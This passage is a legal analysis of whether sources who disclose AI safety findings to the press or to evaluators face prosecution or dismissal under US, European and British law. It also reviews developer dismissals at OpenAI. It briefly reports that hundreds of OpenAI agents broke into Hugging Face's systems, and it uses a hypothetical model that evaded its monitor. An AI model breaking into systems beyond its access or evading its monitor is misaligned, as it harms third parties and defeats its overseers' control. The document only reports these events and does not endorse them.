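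An evaluator who signed a similar agreement would have trouble arguing that *Snepp* doesn't apply. The engineer can argue this more easily, because Snepp made his promise to the government and the Court emphasised the CIA's need to protect its sources abroad. Both *Snepp* and *Boehner* were civil cases, so neither settles whether the government can imprison someone for breaking a promise of silence about a public danger.

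The evaluator's free-speech claim starts with *Pickering v. Board of Education* (1968). An Illinois school board dismissed Marvin Pickering, a teacher, for criticising how it raised and spent money in a letter to a newspaper. The Supreme Court weighed his interest in commenting on public matters against the board's interest in running its schools efficiently, and ruled for Pickering. In *Garcetti v. Ceballos* (2006), the Court excluded speech that employees make as part of their official duties. The evaluator's memo is therefore unprotected, but a conversation with a reporter about the same subject may still count as a citizen's speech. CAISI would argue that developers will stop sharing their models if its staff reveal what they find.

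The government needs stronger reasons to restrict many employees' speech in advance than to discipline one employee for speaking. In *United States v. National Treasury Employees Union* (*NTEU*, 1995), the Court struck down a law that stopped ordinary federal employees from accepting money for speeches and articles, even on subjects unrelated to their jobs. It held that the government must show that the harms such a restriction addresses are real, not conjectural. An evaluator could use *NTEU* to challenge a rule against telling the press about any unpublished test result. The government could respond that its rule covers only confidential information, whereas the law in *NTEU* applied even to a postal worker's paid lectures on religion.

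The evaluator also has a good argument that prosecution needs more justification than dismissal. The Court defers to public employers in cases like *Pickering* because they have work to manage, and managing work doesn't require the power to imprison people. The Fourth Circuit rejected a free-speech defence in the *Morison* prosecution, but that case involved classified photographs. The Supreme Court does not appear to have decided whether the government may imprison a source for giving the press true, unclassified information about a public danger.

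Prosecuting the engineer over act A would be even more awkward for the government. The engineer is not a government employee, so *Pickering* does not give the government an employer's latitude. The government would be protecting the developer's business, which is a weaker reason than national security to punish speech about a danger. A free-speech defence has its best chance here, though *Bartnicki* gives it only partial support and a judge might prefer to dismiss the charge because the finding was not a trade secret.

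### Private contracts and the First Amendment

The First Amendment restricts the government, not private companies. If the developer fires the engineer for talking to a reporter, the engineer has no constitutional claim against it, however important the information. Pickering had such a claim only because his employer was a public school board.

A suit over a confidentiality agreement is slightly different, because a court, which is part of the government, has to enforce the agreement. The Supreme Court considered this in *Cohen v. Cowles Media* (1991). Dan Cohen worked for a Republican campaign for governor of Minnesota in 1982. He gave reporters court records about an opposing candidate after they promised him anonymity. Their editors overruled them and published Cohen's name, and his employer dismissed him the same day.

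Cohen sued the newspapers for breaking the promise. The Court accepted that enforcing it involved government action, but held by five votes to four that the First Amendment did not bar enforcement, because the law on promises applied to everyone and the newspapers had chosen to restrict their own speech. The ruling protected a source, but the same reasoning lets a developer enforce an engineer's promise of silence. The engineer agreed to the restriction when they took the job, so they cannot easily claim that the government imposed it.

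The engineer could still argue from contract law. Courts sometimes refuse to enforce a confidentiality agreement that would hide a crime or a serious danger to the public, and a developer cannot enforce a clause that SB 53 forbids. These arguments are stronger for a report to a regulator than for a newspaper interview, because a judge can say that the engineer had a less damaging way to warn people. The developer would also have to prove its losses to recover more than a token sum, unless the contract fixed an amount in advance.

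*Cohen* does not justify a prosecution. A company may be entitled to compensation when someone breaks a promise to it, but it doesn't follow that the state may imprison that person.

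## How European and British law treat disclosures to the press

An engineer prosecuted in Europe can usually ask the court to weigh the public value of a disclosure against the harm it did. This right comes from Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects freedom of expression in 46 countries, including the United Kingdom. The European Union also gives immunity to sources who meet fixed conditions. British law protects many employees who go to the press, but gives little protection to officials who disclose sensitive government information.

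### The six criteria of *Guja v. Moldova*

The European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg hears complaints against states after the national courts have ruled. It can find that a state violated the Convention and award compensation, but it cannot itself overturn a conviction.

The court's test for sources comes from the case of Iacob Guja, who ran the press department of Moldova's Prosecutor General's Office. Guja gave a newspaper letters suggesting that politicians were interfering in a criminal case against police officers, and the office dismissed him. The judges held unanimously that this violated Article 10, and ordered Moldova to pay him €10,000 in damages, according to the European Court of Human Rights' *Grand Chamber Judgment Guja v. Moldova* (2008). They considered:

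- whether the source had another effective way to raise the problem
- how strong the public interest in the information was
- whether the information was authentic
- how much harm the disclosure did
- whether the source acted in good faith
- how severe the punishment was

No single criterion decides a case. The court first applied the test to a civil servant, but now also applies it to private employees, and to criminal convictions as well as dismissals. Contractors can rely on it too, because the judges look at the actual working relationship rather than their legal status.

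### *Halet v. Luxembourg*

Raphaël Halet worked in Luxembourg for the accounting firm PwC, which prepared tax returns for multinational companies and negotiated favourable tax agreements for them. In 2012 a French television programme exposed those agreements using documents that another PwC employee, Antoine Deltour, had copied. Halet then contacted the programme's journalist and gave him 14 tax returns and two covering letters.

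PwC complained to the authorities. In 2016 a Luxembourg court convicted Halet of several offences, including theft from his employer, fraudulent access to a computer system and breach of professional secrecy. It gave him a nine-month suspended sentence and a €1,000 fine. An appeal court removed the prison sentence but kept the fine. Luxembourg's courts eventually accepted Deltour as a whistleblower, but not Halet.

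Halet took the case to the European Court of Human Rights, where a panel of seven judges ruled against him in 2021. The court's Grand Chamber, a panel of 17, reversed that ruling by 12 votes to 5 in *Halet v. Luxembourg* (2023).

Employees should normally tell a manager or a competent authority before going to the press. But PwC's tax work was legal and part of its ordinary business, so the judges saw no point in Halet asking his managers to stop it. They accepted that he could go straight to the media.

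**Authenticity.** Nobody disputed that the documents were genuine. The judges added that sources do not lose protection just because their information later proves wrong, if they checked it as carefully as they could.

**Good faith.** Halet had not acted for profit or to harm PwC.

**Public interest.** The appeal court had objected that Halet's documents contained no "essential, new and previously unknown" information. The Strasbourg judges thought this test too strict, because a public debate can continue for years and people may have to raise an alarm several times before anyone acts. They also thought taxpayers could understand a famous company's tax return more easily than a complicated tax agreement.

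The appeal court had counted only the harm to PwC. The firm's reputation had suffered, but its turnover grew after one difficult year. The Grand Chamber also counted the harm to PwC's clients and the public interest in preventing theft and protecting professional secrecy, but still found that the value of the disclosure outweighed all of this.

Halet had lost his job and been convicted. The judges gave the conviction more weight than the size of the fine, because a conviction could discourage others from speaking out. Luxembourg had to pay him €15,000 in damages and €40,000 in costs.

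The Grand Chamber also treated the public interest in a disclosure as strongest when it reveals unlawful conduct, weaker when the conduct is legal but reprehensible, and weakest when the information only contributes to a controversy about whether the public is being harmed.

All five dissenting judges objected to the last category. Four of them wrote jointly that almost anything could fall into it, even a politician's health or bank balance. They also thought it unfair to fault the Luxembourg courts for not applying criteria that the Grand Chamber had only just revised. The joint dissent is right that the test has become harder to predict, which matters to someone deciding whether to risk prosecution. By contrast, Verfassungsblog's *New Wine in Old Bottles* (2023) criticised the judgment for still protecting whistleblowers too little.

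### The engineer's memo under the European test

Suppose the engineer works for a developer in Paris and faces prosecution for giving a reporter the memo of results (act B) or the version that also reveals the training method (act C).

| Criterion | Act B: the memo of results | Act C: the memo with the training method |
|---|---|---|
| Other channels | The engineer should usually have reported the failure first | The same |
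| Public interest | Strong | Strong for the finding, but weak for the method unless it helps to explain the danger |
| Authenticity | Met, if the engineer checked the results as far as possible | The same |
| Harm | Mainly to the developer's reputation | Also the loss of an advantage over competitors, and perhaps misuse of the method |
| Good faith | Met, unless the engineer wanted money or revenge | Probably met, but needless detail could raise doubts |
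| Punishment | Any conviction would be difficult to justify | A small fine might be justifiable |

The engineer's main difficulty in act B is the first criterion. Halet could not expect PwC to give up its ordinary business, whereas a developer can fix a monitoring system. An engineer who went straight to the press would need to show that managers were unlikely to act or would retaliate. The court rejected a complaint by Bathellier, an energy company employee dismissed after he drafted a letter to a local official about the state of the company's electricity networks. He had known about the company's internal channels and gave no convincing reason for not using them.

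A court could decide Act C either way. *Halet* shows that disclosing confidential documents can deserve protection even when the source took them unlawfully, but the documents in that case made the tax practices understandable. Details of a training method may not help readers understand that a monitor failed. An engineer who removed the pages on the training method before handing over the memo would have a much stronger case.

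A case about a chemical factory is closer to AI safety. Ishkhan Aghajanyan, a senior researcher at the Nairit factory in Armenia, had warned his managers several times about stored chemical waste. In 2010 he told a newspaper that 1,000 tons of it could ignite at any moment. The factory dismissed him, and the Armenian courts upheld the dismissal because the factory's internal rules treated information about stored materials and experiments as commercial secrets.

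In *Aghajanyan v. Armenia* (2024), the European Court of Human Rights unanimously found a violation. The Armenian courts had never considered the public interest in the warning, Aghajanyan's motives, his earlier reports or the actual harm to the factory. According to news articles he submitted, there was an explosion and fire in 2017 where the factory stored the waste.

*Aghajanyan* suggests that a developer in Europe cannot defeat a safety source's claim just by calling the information secret. But the judges faulted the Armenian courts for failing to weigh the interests at stake, and did not say that every researcher in Aghajanyan's position must win. The case concerned a dismissal rather than a prosecution, and the judgment came 14 years after his interview.

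### When EU law gives a source immunity

The EU's Whistleblower Directive is less flexible than the Strasbourg test but gives a source more certainty, because a court does not have to decide whether the public benefit outweighed the harm. Under Article 21 of the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019), a source who meets the directive's conditions does not "incur liability of any kind" for the disclosure. That includes criminal liability, so the directive provides immunity as well as protection from retaliation.

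The information must concern a breach of EU law in one of the areas the directive covers, such as product safety, public health or network security. Conduct that defeats the purpose of those rules also counts, even if it is not strictly unlawful. The engineer must have had reasonable grounds to believe that the information was true and that disclosing it was necessary to reveal the breach.

Article 15 sets further conditions for going public. A source can meet them in one of three ways:

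1. The source reported the breach to a competent authority, either directly or after reporting internally, and nobody took appropriate action in time. An authority normally has three months to respond, or six in justified cases.
2. The source reasonably believes that the breach may be an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, such as an emergency or a risk of irreversible damage.
3. The source reasonably believes that going to the authority would risk retaliation or would probably achieve nothing, for example because officials are colluding with the company.

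An engineer who has told only a manager does not meet the first condition. The second condition could cover a dangerous model that the developer is about to release, but the engineer would have to explain why disclosure could not wait for an official response. A model that evaded its monitor once, in a sealed test, would be a weak example of imminent danger.

Article 15 does not apply where a country has its own system for protecting people who go directly to the press. Sweden's is the best known. Its constitution allows people, with some exceptions, to give journalists information for publication without punishment, and forbids public authorities from trying to identify the source.

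The directive treats obtaining information separately from disclosing it. A source is not liable for obtaining information unless doing so was a "self-standing criminal offence", which national criminal law still governs. The preamble gives trespassing and hacking as examples. Under the preamble, people may also copy documents they can lawfully access, even if their contract forbids it. An engineer who copied the memo from an ordinary work folder would therefore usually be safe, but one who broke into a restricted folder could face a hacking charge.

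This exception is a particular problem for act D, the secret recording. German law makes it a crime to record someone's private conversation without their consent, even if the person recording takes part in it. An engineer who gave the recording to a reporter in Berlin might have immunity for disclosing it but not for making it. The engineer could still invoke Article 10 of the Convention, since Halet won even though his convictions included theft and computer fraud.

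For act C, Article 21 protects the disclosure of trade secrets only if the engineer reasonably believed it was necessary to reveal the breach. If the training method itself broke the rules, publishing it might be necessary, but if the memo mentioned the method only as background, the engineer would probably have no immunity for disclosing it.

The directive does not override rules on classified information or limit the power of EU countries to protect national security. It also requires EU countries to penalize people who knowingly disclose false information. Nobody can sign away the directive's protection in an employment contract or confidentiality agreement.

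### The exception for trade secrets

Article 5 of the EU's 2016 Trade Secrets Directive contains a separate exception. Courts must reject a company's claim if the defendant disclosed the secret to reveal misconduct, wrongdoing or illegal activity and acted to protect the general public interest, or if the defendant was exercising the right to freedom of expression and information. Unlike the Whistleblower Directive, Article 5 does not require the source to contact an authority first, and the wrongdoing does not have to violate EU law.

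Article 5 applies only to civil claims, so each country decides whether its criminal law has a similar exception. Germany has one, because its trade secrets law permits disclosures that reveal illegal acts or other misconduct and are suited to protecting the public interest, and the criminal offence does not cover permitted disclosures. A German court could therefore acquit an engineer who leaked a trade secret to expose a developer's misconduct. It is less clear whether the law would protect an engineer who revealed a danger that was nobody's fault.

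### What the AI Act adds

Since 2 August 2026, Article 87 of the EU's AI Act has extended the Whistleblower Directive to people who report breaches of the Act. Before that date, according to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, a source had to show that the problem broke another law, such as one on product safety, privacy or information security.

The European Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, began enforcing the Act on the same day. People with a professional connection to a developer can use its secure inbox to report a suspected violation and answer follow-up questions without giving their names. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) notes that the separate complaints tool does not allow anonymous reports, so an engineer who wants to remain anonymous would need to use the inbox.

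The engineer's finding still has to point to a breach. According to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*, providers of the most advanced general-purpose models must address risks of large-scale harm, including cyberattacks and loss of control over a model. A developer might break the law if it knew that a model evaded its monitor and did nothing to assess or reduce the risk, but the evasion alone is not a breach. Many of the Act's rules on high-risk systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job, will not apply until December 2027 or August 2028. Until then, a source who reveals a danger in one of those systems may have no AI Act breach to report.

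Suppose the engineer in Paris reports to the AI Office and hears nothing for three months. Unless the office had a good reason to take longer, the engineer could then give a journalist the information needed to reveal the breach and have immunity in France. The same steps would not protect an engineer in San Francisco from an American prosecutor. Even the report to the AI Office would fall outside the US trade secret immunity, which covers only disclosures to American officials and lawyers.

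### British employees who go to the press

The UK left the EU without adopting the Whistleblower Directive. Its main whistleblower law, in the Employment Rights Act 1996, forbids employers to dismiss or mistreat workers for certain disclosures, but does not give them immunity from prosecution. Unlike most American laws for private employees, it can protect someone who tells a newspaper about a danger to the public.

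Under section 43B, the worker must reasonably believe that the disclosure is in the public interest and tends to show one of several kinds of wrongdoing or danger. One is that someone's health or safety "has been, is being or is likely to be endangered". The danger does not have to arise at work or involve a breach of the law.

The word "likely" could be a serious obstacle for an AI source. In *Kraus v Penson* (2003), a case about a different part of section 43B, an appeal tribunal read it to mean probable or more probable than not. An engineer who thinks a model has a 5% chance of causing a disaster may reasonably consider that risk intolerable, but would not believe that disaster is likely. The engineer might do better to show that the developer is probably breaking a legal obligation, or is concealing evidence that it has done so.

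Sections 43G and 43H add conditions for telling the press. In both, the worker must reasonably believe that the information is substantially true, must not act for personal gain, and must behave reasonably in all the circumstances. Section 43G also requires one of the following:

- The worker has already told the employer or an official regulator substantially the same thing.
- The worker reasonably believes that the employer would retaliate for such a report.
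- No official regulator covers the subject, and the worker reasonably believes that the employer would conceal or destroy the evidence.

Section 43H removes these conditions if the problem is "exceptionally serious". A tribunal deciding whether the worker behaved reasonably must pay particular attention to who received the information. Giving it to an experienced reporter who will leave out dangerous details is easier to defend than posting it online.

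Employees have won such cases. In *Collins v National Trust* (2006), an employment tribunal ruled for a warden who had told a local newspaper about a confidential draft report on contaminated land. The facts resemble act B, except that scientists understand contaminated land far better than they understand a model that evades its monitor.

The law protects the disclosure but not necessarily how the worker gathered the evidence. In *Bolton School v Evans* (2006), a teacher broke into his school's computer system to prove it was insecure, then told the head teacher. The Court of Appeal held that the school had lawfully disciplined him for breaking in.

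Section 43B(3) removes protection if the worker "commits an offence by making" the disclosure. An official whose disclosure breaches the Official Secrets Act can therefore lose their job protection and be imprisoned, much as an official who violates § 1905 can in the United States. A breach of confidentiality does not remove protection, because it is not a crime.

Workers whose disclosures do not meet these conditions may still be able to argue that their dismissal was unfair. According to *Case Law Update*, a note by the British law firm Rollits, they cannot sue a private employer directly under Article 10 but can argue that tribunals should take it into account. Murray (2024), in *Towards a More Conventional Approach*, found that English tribunals take Article 10 into account inconsistently and suggested that *Aghajanyan* was a reason to review their approach.

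British courts have also weighed the public interest when companies sue. In *Lion Laboratories v Evans* (1984), two former employees of a company that made police breath-testing machines gave the press internal documents casting doubt on the machines' accuracy. Courts were convicting drivers based on the machines' readings. The Court of Appeal refused to keep blocking publication because the public interest in avoiding wrongful convictions outweighed the company's right to confidentiality. A developer that sold an unreliable monitoring system to hospitals or the police would have similar difficulty stopping a newspaper from publishing the engineer's memo.

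### Criminal charges against British engineers

Britain has no general equivalent of the American crime of trade secret theft. In *Oxford v Moss* (1978), a student obtained an exam paper before the exam, intending to read it and put it back. The court held that the information on the paper was not property, so he had not stolen it. A prosecutor charging an engineer over act B would need another offence, such as unauthorised access to a computer or dishonest abuse of a position of financial trust.

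Section 2 of the National Security Act 2023 made it an offence to obtain or disclose a trade secret if the person knows, or ought reasonably to know, that they are not authorised to do so. The maximum sentence is 14 years in prison. The prosecutor does not have to show a threat to national security, but must show that the defendant acted for a foreign power or intended to benefit one.

An engineer who gives the training method to a British newspaper has no such link to a foreign government, even if that government later reads the article. An engineer who gives it to a foreign state broadcaster might have one, depending on how closely the government controls the broadcaster and what the engineer knew. If the offence applies, its wording does not allow a public interest defence.

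### Officials at the AI Security Institute

The UK's AI Security Institute is part of a government department, so its staff are civil servants. Suppose one of its evaluators discovers that a commercial model can evade its monitor and tells a reporter (act A). Britain has no equivalent of § 1905, the US law that makes it a crime for officials in general to reveal companies' information. The evaluator's risk of prosecution is much greater if the finding also concerns defence, intelligence, foreign relations or crime.

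Under Britain's Official Secrets Act 1989, disclosing certain kinds of official information can carry up to two years in prison, whether or not the information is marked as classified. For most civil servants, prosecutors must prove that the disclosure caused a kind of damage listed in the Act, such as harm to the work of the intelligence services or the capability of the armed forces. Civil servants have a defence if they did not know, and had no reasonable cause to believe, that the information was of a protected kind or that disclosing it would do such damage.

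Three kinds of AI finding could fall within the Act more easily than an evaluator might expect:

- **Results from a foreign government.** The Act covers confidential information obtained from another state, which could include test results that CAISI shared with the Institute. The fact that the information is confidential may be enough to show that disclosing it was likely to cause damage.
- **Instructions for misuse.** The Act also covers information likely to lead to a crime if disclosed. A detailed method for making a model assist with cyberattacks could qualify, whereas the bare fact that the model can do so probably would not.
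- **Work with the intelligence agencies.** The government can formally notify officials who do such work that stricter rules apply to them. They then commit a crime by disclosing any information about security or intelligence that they learned through that work, whether or not it does damage.

The Act has no public-interest defence. David Shayler, a former officer of the security service MI5, gave documents to a newspaper in 1997 and said he was exposing wrongdoing. In *R v Shayler* (2002), the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that he could not use this as a defence. The judges thought the law was compatible with Article 10 because Shayler could have raised his concerns with senior officials, or asked permission to publish and gone to court if they refused. He was later sentenced to six months in prison.

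*Shayler* came before *Guja* and *Halet*, so an evaluator could now argue that a British court must apply all six criteria before convicting anyone. The government would reply that official channels still exist and that Halet revealed tax returns, not state secrets. But the European Court of Human Rights has also ruled for a Romanian intelligence employee convicted of disclosing recordings of tapped telephone calls, according to its case-law summary, *Article 10 Whistle-blowing*. British courts have not settled how far these decisions weaken *Shayler*.

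Prosecutors could instead charge misconduct in public office, a common-law offence with a maximum sentence of life in prison. The official must have wilfully misconducted themselves, without reasonable excuse or justification, so seriously as to abuse the public's trust. The government's Public Office (Accountability) Bill, as introduced in September 2025, would replace this offence with new statutory ones. One would cover officials who use their position to gain a benefit or cause a detriment in a way that a reasonable person would consider seriously improper. An evaluator who made a disclosure before any such change took effect could still be charged with the common-law offence.

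A jury can consider how the disclosure affected the public when deciding whether misconduct was serious enough to convict. In *R v Chapman* (2015), a case about newspapers paying officials for stories, the Court of Appeal overturned several convictions because the judge had not properly explained how serious the misconduct had to be. The evaluator could therefore argue that warning the public about a danger did not abuse the public's trust.

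Accepting payment makes it much harder for a source to claim protection as a whistleblower. Robert Norman, a prison officer, received more than £10,000 from a tabloid journalist for information about his prison, and a court sentenced him to 20 months in prison for misconduct in public office. He complained to the European Court of Human Rights, which found no violation and did not regard him as a whistleblower, because the public interest had not been his only concern.

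Christopher Galley's case is more encouraging for an evaluator who takes no money. Galley, a Home Office civil servant, passed internal documents to an opposition politician, and newspapers published several stories based on them. Galley lost his job, but in 2009 the chief prosecutor, Keir Starmer, decided not to charge him, partly because the documents did not contain secret information or affect national security. A prosecutor could still decide to charge an evaluator who disclosed an AI evaluation, particularly if developers responded by refusing to share their models with the Institute.

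### Whether a court may weigh the public value

American and British courts treat officials who disclose protected government information more similarly than the two countries' whistleblower laws suggest. Neither country allows a general defence that the public needed to know. However, a British defendant can take the case to the European Court of Human Rights, where the judges will weigh the disclosure's value directly. An American defendant can argue that a prosecution violates the First Amendment, but the Supreme Court has not established a similar test for sources facing criminal charges.

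Britain does have a public-interest defence for some offences. The Data Protection Act 2018 makes it a crime to disclose personal data without the consent of the organisation responsible for it, but a defendant who proves that the disclosure was justified in the public interest is not guilty. This could help an engineer whose memo contains users' conversations with the model. However, the offence carries only a fine, so the defence is available where the penalty is lightest.

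A jury can also acquit against the judge's advice. Clive Ponting, a defence official, gave a member of Parliament documents about the sinking of the Argentine warship *General Belgrano* in the 1982 Falklands War. At his trial in 1985, the judge told the jury that the interests of the state were whatever the government of the day said they were, but the jury acquitted him. Four years later, Parliament replaced the law with one that did not include a public-interest defence.

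## How AI developers have dealt with staff suspected of disclosing safety information

AI developers have mostly responded to suspected leaks of safety information by dismissing staff. Most of the public cases come from OpenAI, including the best documented, its dismissal of Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang in October 2026. OpenAI suspected them of passing confidential information to an outside safety evaluator, not to a journalist, and nobody has reported a criminal charge against any of them.

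### The OpenAI dismissals of October 2026

All three worked on safety. In 2025, before joining OpenAI, Korbak and Balesni led a paper, which Wang co-authored, on the value of a model's chain of thought. A chain of thought is the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, which people can read for signs of misbehaviour. By the summer of 2026, staff at several AI companies were discussing designs that would let models reason for longer while writing less of it down.

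Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the nonprofit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid such designs. Balesni and some colleagues wrote a similar proposal inside OpenAI. Balesni says he shared the OpenAI proposal with Greenblatt after removing company secrets and getting OpenAI's permission to discuss it with him, according to a *Wall Street Journal* investigation republished by Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*.

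In July, hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, investigate the incident, and made Korbak its technical contact. METR then hired Greenblatt, whom OpenAI later suspected of receiving its secrets, to help read the logs.

The limits of that investigation were disputed from the start. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave the outside researchers six days. Mia Glaese, the vice president in charge of research and safety, wanted to keep them from seeing the company's intellectual property, while Korbak complained internally that METR would not get enough access. He communicated with Greenblatt on OpenAI's Slack and on Signal, which OpenAI had not approved.

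On 1 September the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's new model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. Within weeks OpenAI was investigating the leak. Its security staff examined the researchers' personal phones and found that some of them had turned on disappearing messages in their Signal chats with Greenblatt. About a week later the company called the three researchers to separate meetings, all at 2 p.m., and dismissed them.

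Each reports a different explanation. Korbak says OpenAI told him orally that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. Balesni says a manager told him the company no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations", according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), an NPR report. Wang says the reason was that she had opened an executive's email. OpenAI had given her access to the inbox for recruiting. She says she had asked the IT department to remove that access, and that she opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported this within minutes. OpenAI told the *Journal* that it had no problem with the access, which makes its objection harder to understand.

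In a statement printed by The Indian Express (2026), OpenAI said it had found a "significant breach of trust" beyond what the researchers had described. It told NPR that all three had broken its policies more than once, and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. It also said that using Signal was not the only reason for the dismissals. It has not said publicly what information they mishandled.

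The researchers deny being the source of the Astra story. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to the company's safety oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote that they did not know who the source was and that the article had damaged their own efforts to get developers to agree on limits. They also said they had not told the press about their dismissals. Greenblatt denies giving confidential information to The Information or any other reporter.

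The denials are plausible, but the three may still have told Greenblatt something that OpenAI considered secret. According to the letter, OpenAI was writing its policies "in real time" during the Hugging Face investigation, so the researchers may have broken a rule while reasonably believing that their jobs allowed what they did. Outsiders cannot tell without knowing what OpenAI found on the phones.

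### Whether the researchers could have faced charges

The conduct described publicly would have been difficult to prosecute. A safety researcher who hears about a model's design in order to criticise it gains no obvious commercial advantage, so the economic benefit that § 1832 requires would be hard to prove. Korbak could also argue that OpenAI had authorised him to talk to METR. Wang's login to the inbox still worked, so opening a message was probably not a federal computer crime under *Van Buren*. The disappearing messages would matter only if someone had used them to obstruct a federal investigation, and no federal investigation of the three is known.

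None of this would have saved their jobs. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, knew of no law protecting disclosures to outside safety groups and thought there probably should not be one. He withheld judgment on whether OpenAI had acted properly.

A developer may depend on evaluators to check its work, and its staff may need to speak to them frankly, but these conversations have little more legal protection than conversations with a reporter. The main difference is that the developer can authorize staff to speak to evaluators.

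### The warning of a chilling effect and the response in Congress

The researchers mainly objected to the effect on the people still at OpenAI. They wrote that former colleagues had become afraid to speak and that employees could no longer tell what the company allowed. Korbak told the *Journal* that colleagues now feared both talking to outside groups and raising safety concerns. OpenAI replied that it does not dismiss people for raising concerns, that it agreed with the letter's recommendations, and that safety debates happen there every day.

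Korbak's account is second-hand and comes from someone with a grievance, so it is weak evidence of how many people have stopped talking. But the mechanism is plausible, because an employee who does not know which conversation got a colleague dismissed has reason to avoid all such conversations, including permitted ones. These employees reportedly fear losing their jobs rather than going to prison.

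On the day the news broke, Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, said that OpenAI appeared to be firing whistleblowers. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he and 19 other House Democrats sent 11 sets of questions to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, on 29 October. They asked what the three dismissed staff had shared, with whom, and why it justified dismissal. They also asked Altman to promise not to dismiss whistleblowers who share safety information. The deadline was 13 November, and OpenAI does not appear to have published a reply.

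The letter also shows why lawmakers care about press sources. Citing *The New York Times*, it said that two OpenAI employees had warned executives, months before the Hugging Face break-in, that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. It said executives had replied that the tests needed to move quickly so the models could ship on time. Casar had already written to OpenAI about its security, but the company did not mention these warnings in its reply of 31 August.

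### OpenAI's new agreements with outside evaluators

The three researchers had feared that OpenAI would use their dismissals as an excuse to shut evaluators out, but on 16 November it signed agreements with four outside organisations (METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire) to assess parts of its safety work.

These agreements are narrower than what Altman had endorsed on 12 September, when he said it was a great idea to give independent evaluators "employee-like access". The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, points out that they are short pilots without access to Slack, and that none involves checking whether OpenAI keeps its safety commitments. The dismissed researchers called this a retreat from Altman's pledge.

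Under Apollo's terms, it may not publish information from conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. An employee who tells Apollo about an ignored warning can therefore influence its assessment, but the public may never see the warning in a recognisable form.

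Anthropic has taken a different approach. It announced a deal giving METR's staff employee-like access, and told its own employees to share information with them except in certain categories it considers especially likely to leak, such as model architectures. Engineers may dislike that exception, but they know about it. The OpenAI researchers had asked for clear rules of this kind.

TheWrap's *Sam Altman Says He Doesn't Know if Anthropic's AI Development Is Safe* reports that California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November over the Hugging Face incident. The lawsuit accuses the company of failing to contain experimental AI systems. OpenAI disputes the accusation.

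### Leopold Aschenbrenner

In April 2024, OpenAI dismissed two safety researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, over alleged leaks. Aschenbrenner worked on the team responsible for controlling future AI systems smarter than people, and Izmailov had spent time on the same team. The first reports did not say what they had allegedly leaked, according to Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*.

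Aschenbrenner later said in a podcast interview that he had shared a brainstorming document about preparing for advanced AI with three outside researchers, after checking it for sensitive material. He said such sharing was normal at OpenAI. In 2023 he had written an internal memo warning that the company's security was too weak to stop foreign governments from stealing its technology. He said the company told him this memo was a major reason he was dismissed rather than given a warning. OpenAI denied that his security concerns had led to his departure.

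The 2026 dismissals closely resemble those of Aschenbrenner and Izmailov. In both cases the alleged recipients were outside researchers, the staff said they had removed anything sensitive, and OpenAI said the dismissals were unrelated to concerns the staff had raised. No criminal charge against Aschenbrenner or Izmailov has come to light either.

Aschenbrenner's warning about security later gained some support. The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years* reports that, according to former employees who spoke to Reuters, anyone at OpenAI with access to its code could see technical details of many projects. OpenAI says it keeps its most sensitive projects in separate, restricted systems, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI, avertizată ani la rând de propriii angajați. Problemele de securitate dezvăluite* (2026). In a criminal case, a defendant could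 cite wide internal access to argue that the company had not taken reasonable measures to keep the information secret. Wide access also makes a leaker harder to identify.

### Non-disparagement terms and the complaint to the SEC

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements that barred them for life from criticising the company, and threatened to cancel shares they had already earned if they refused. Those who signed were also barred from saying that the agreement existed, and could face serious consequences for criticising the company even if they revealed no secrets.

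Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on AI governance, left OpenAI that spring and said he had given up his equity to stay free to criticise the company, according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*. After the news site Vox published the non-disparagement terms in OpenAI's exit documents, Altman said he was embarrassed by them. OpenAI removed the terms and told most former employees that it would not enforce them. Two months later, Anthropic acknowledged that some of its severance agreements had also contained non-disparagement terms and said it was removing them.

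In July 2024, whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission that OpenAI's agreements could penalise workers who raised concerns with federal regulators and made them waive their right to whistleblower rewards, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Whistleblowers*. An SEC rule forbids companies from impeding people who want to report possible securities violations to the agency. OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to make such reports. The SEC does not appear to have announced any action.

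The complaint concerned reports to regulators, so even if it had fully succeeded, it would not have given anyone a right to talk to the press. But it probably helped make OpenAI more open about its rules, and the company published its reporting policy that October. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* questions how much of this was public relations.

### The "Right to Warn" letter

The best-known demand for a right to go public came in June 2024, between the row over non-disparagement and the SEC complaint. *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* was an open letter from 11 current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind. Some signed anonymously. They asked developers for four commitments:

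1. To stop using agreements that forbid criticism of the company over risks, and not to retaliate for such criticism.
2. To let staff report risks anonymously to the board, to regulators and to an independent organisation with relevant expertise.
3. To allow staff to raise risks publicly, as long as they protect trade secrets.
4. Not to retaliate against staff who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

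The fourth commitment would cover an engineer who gives a memo to a reporter. The signatories accepted that staff should avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily and should use an adequate anonymous process first if one exists. Until such a process exists, the signatories said, people should remain free to tell the public.

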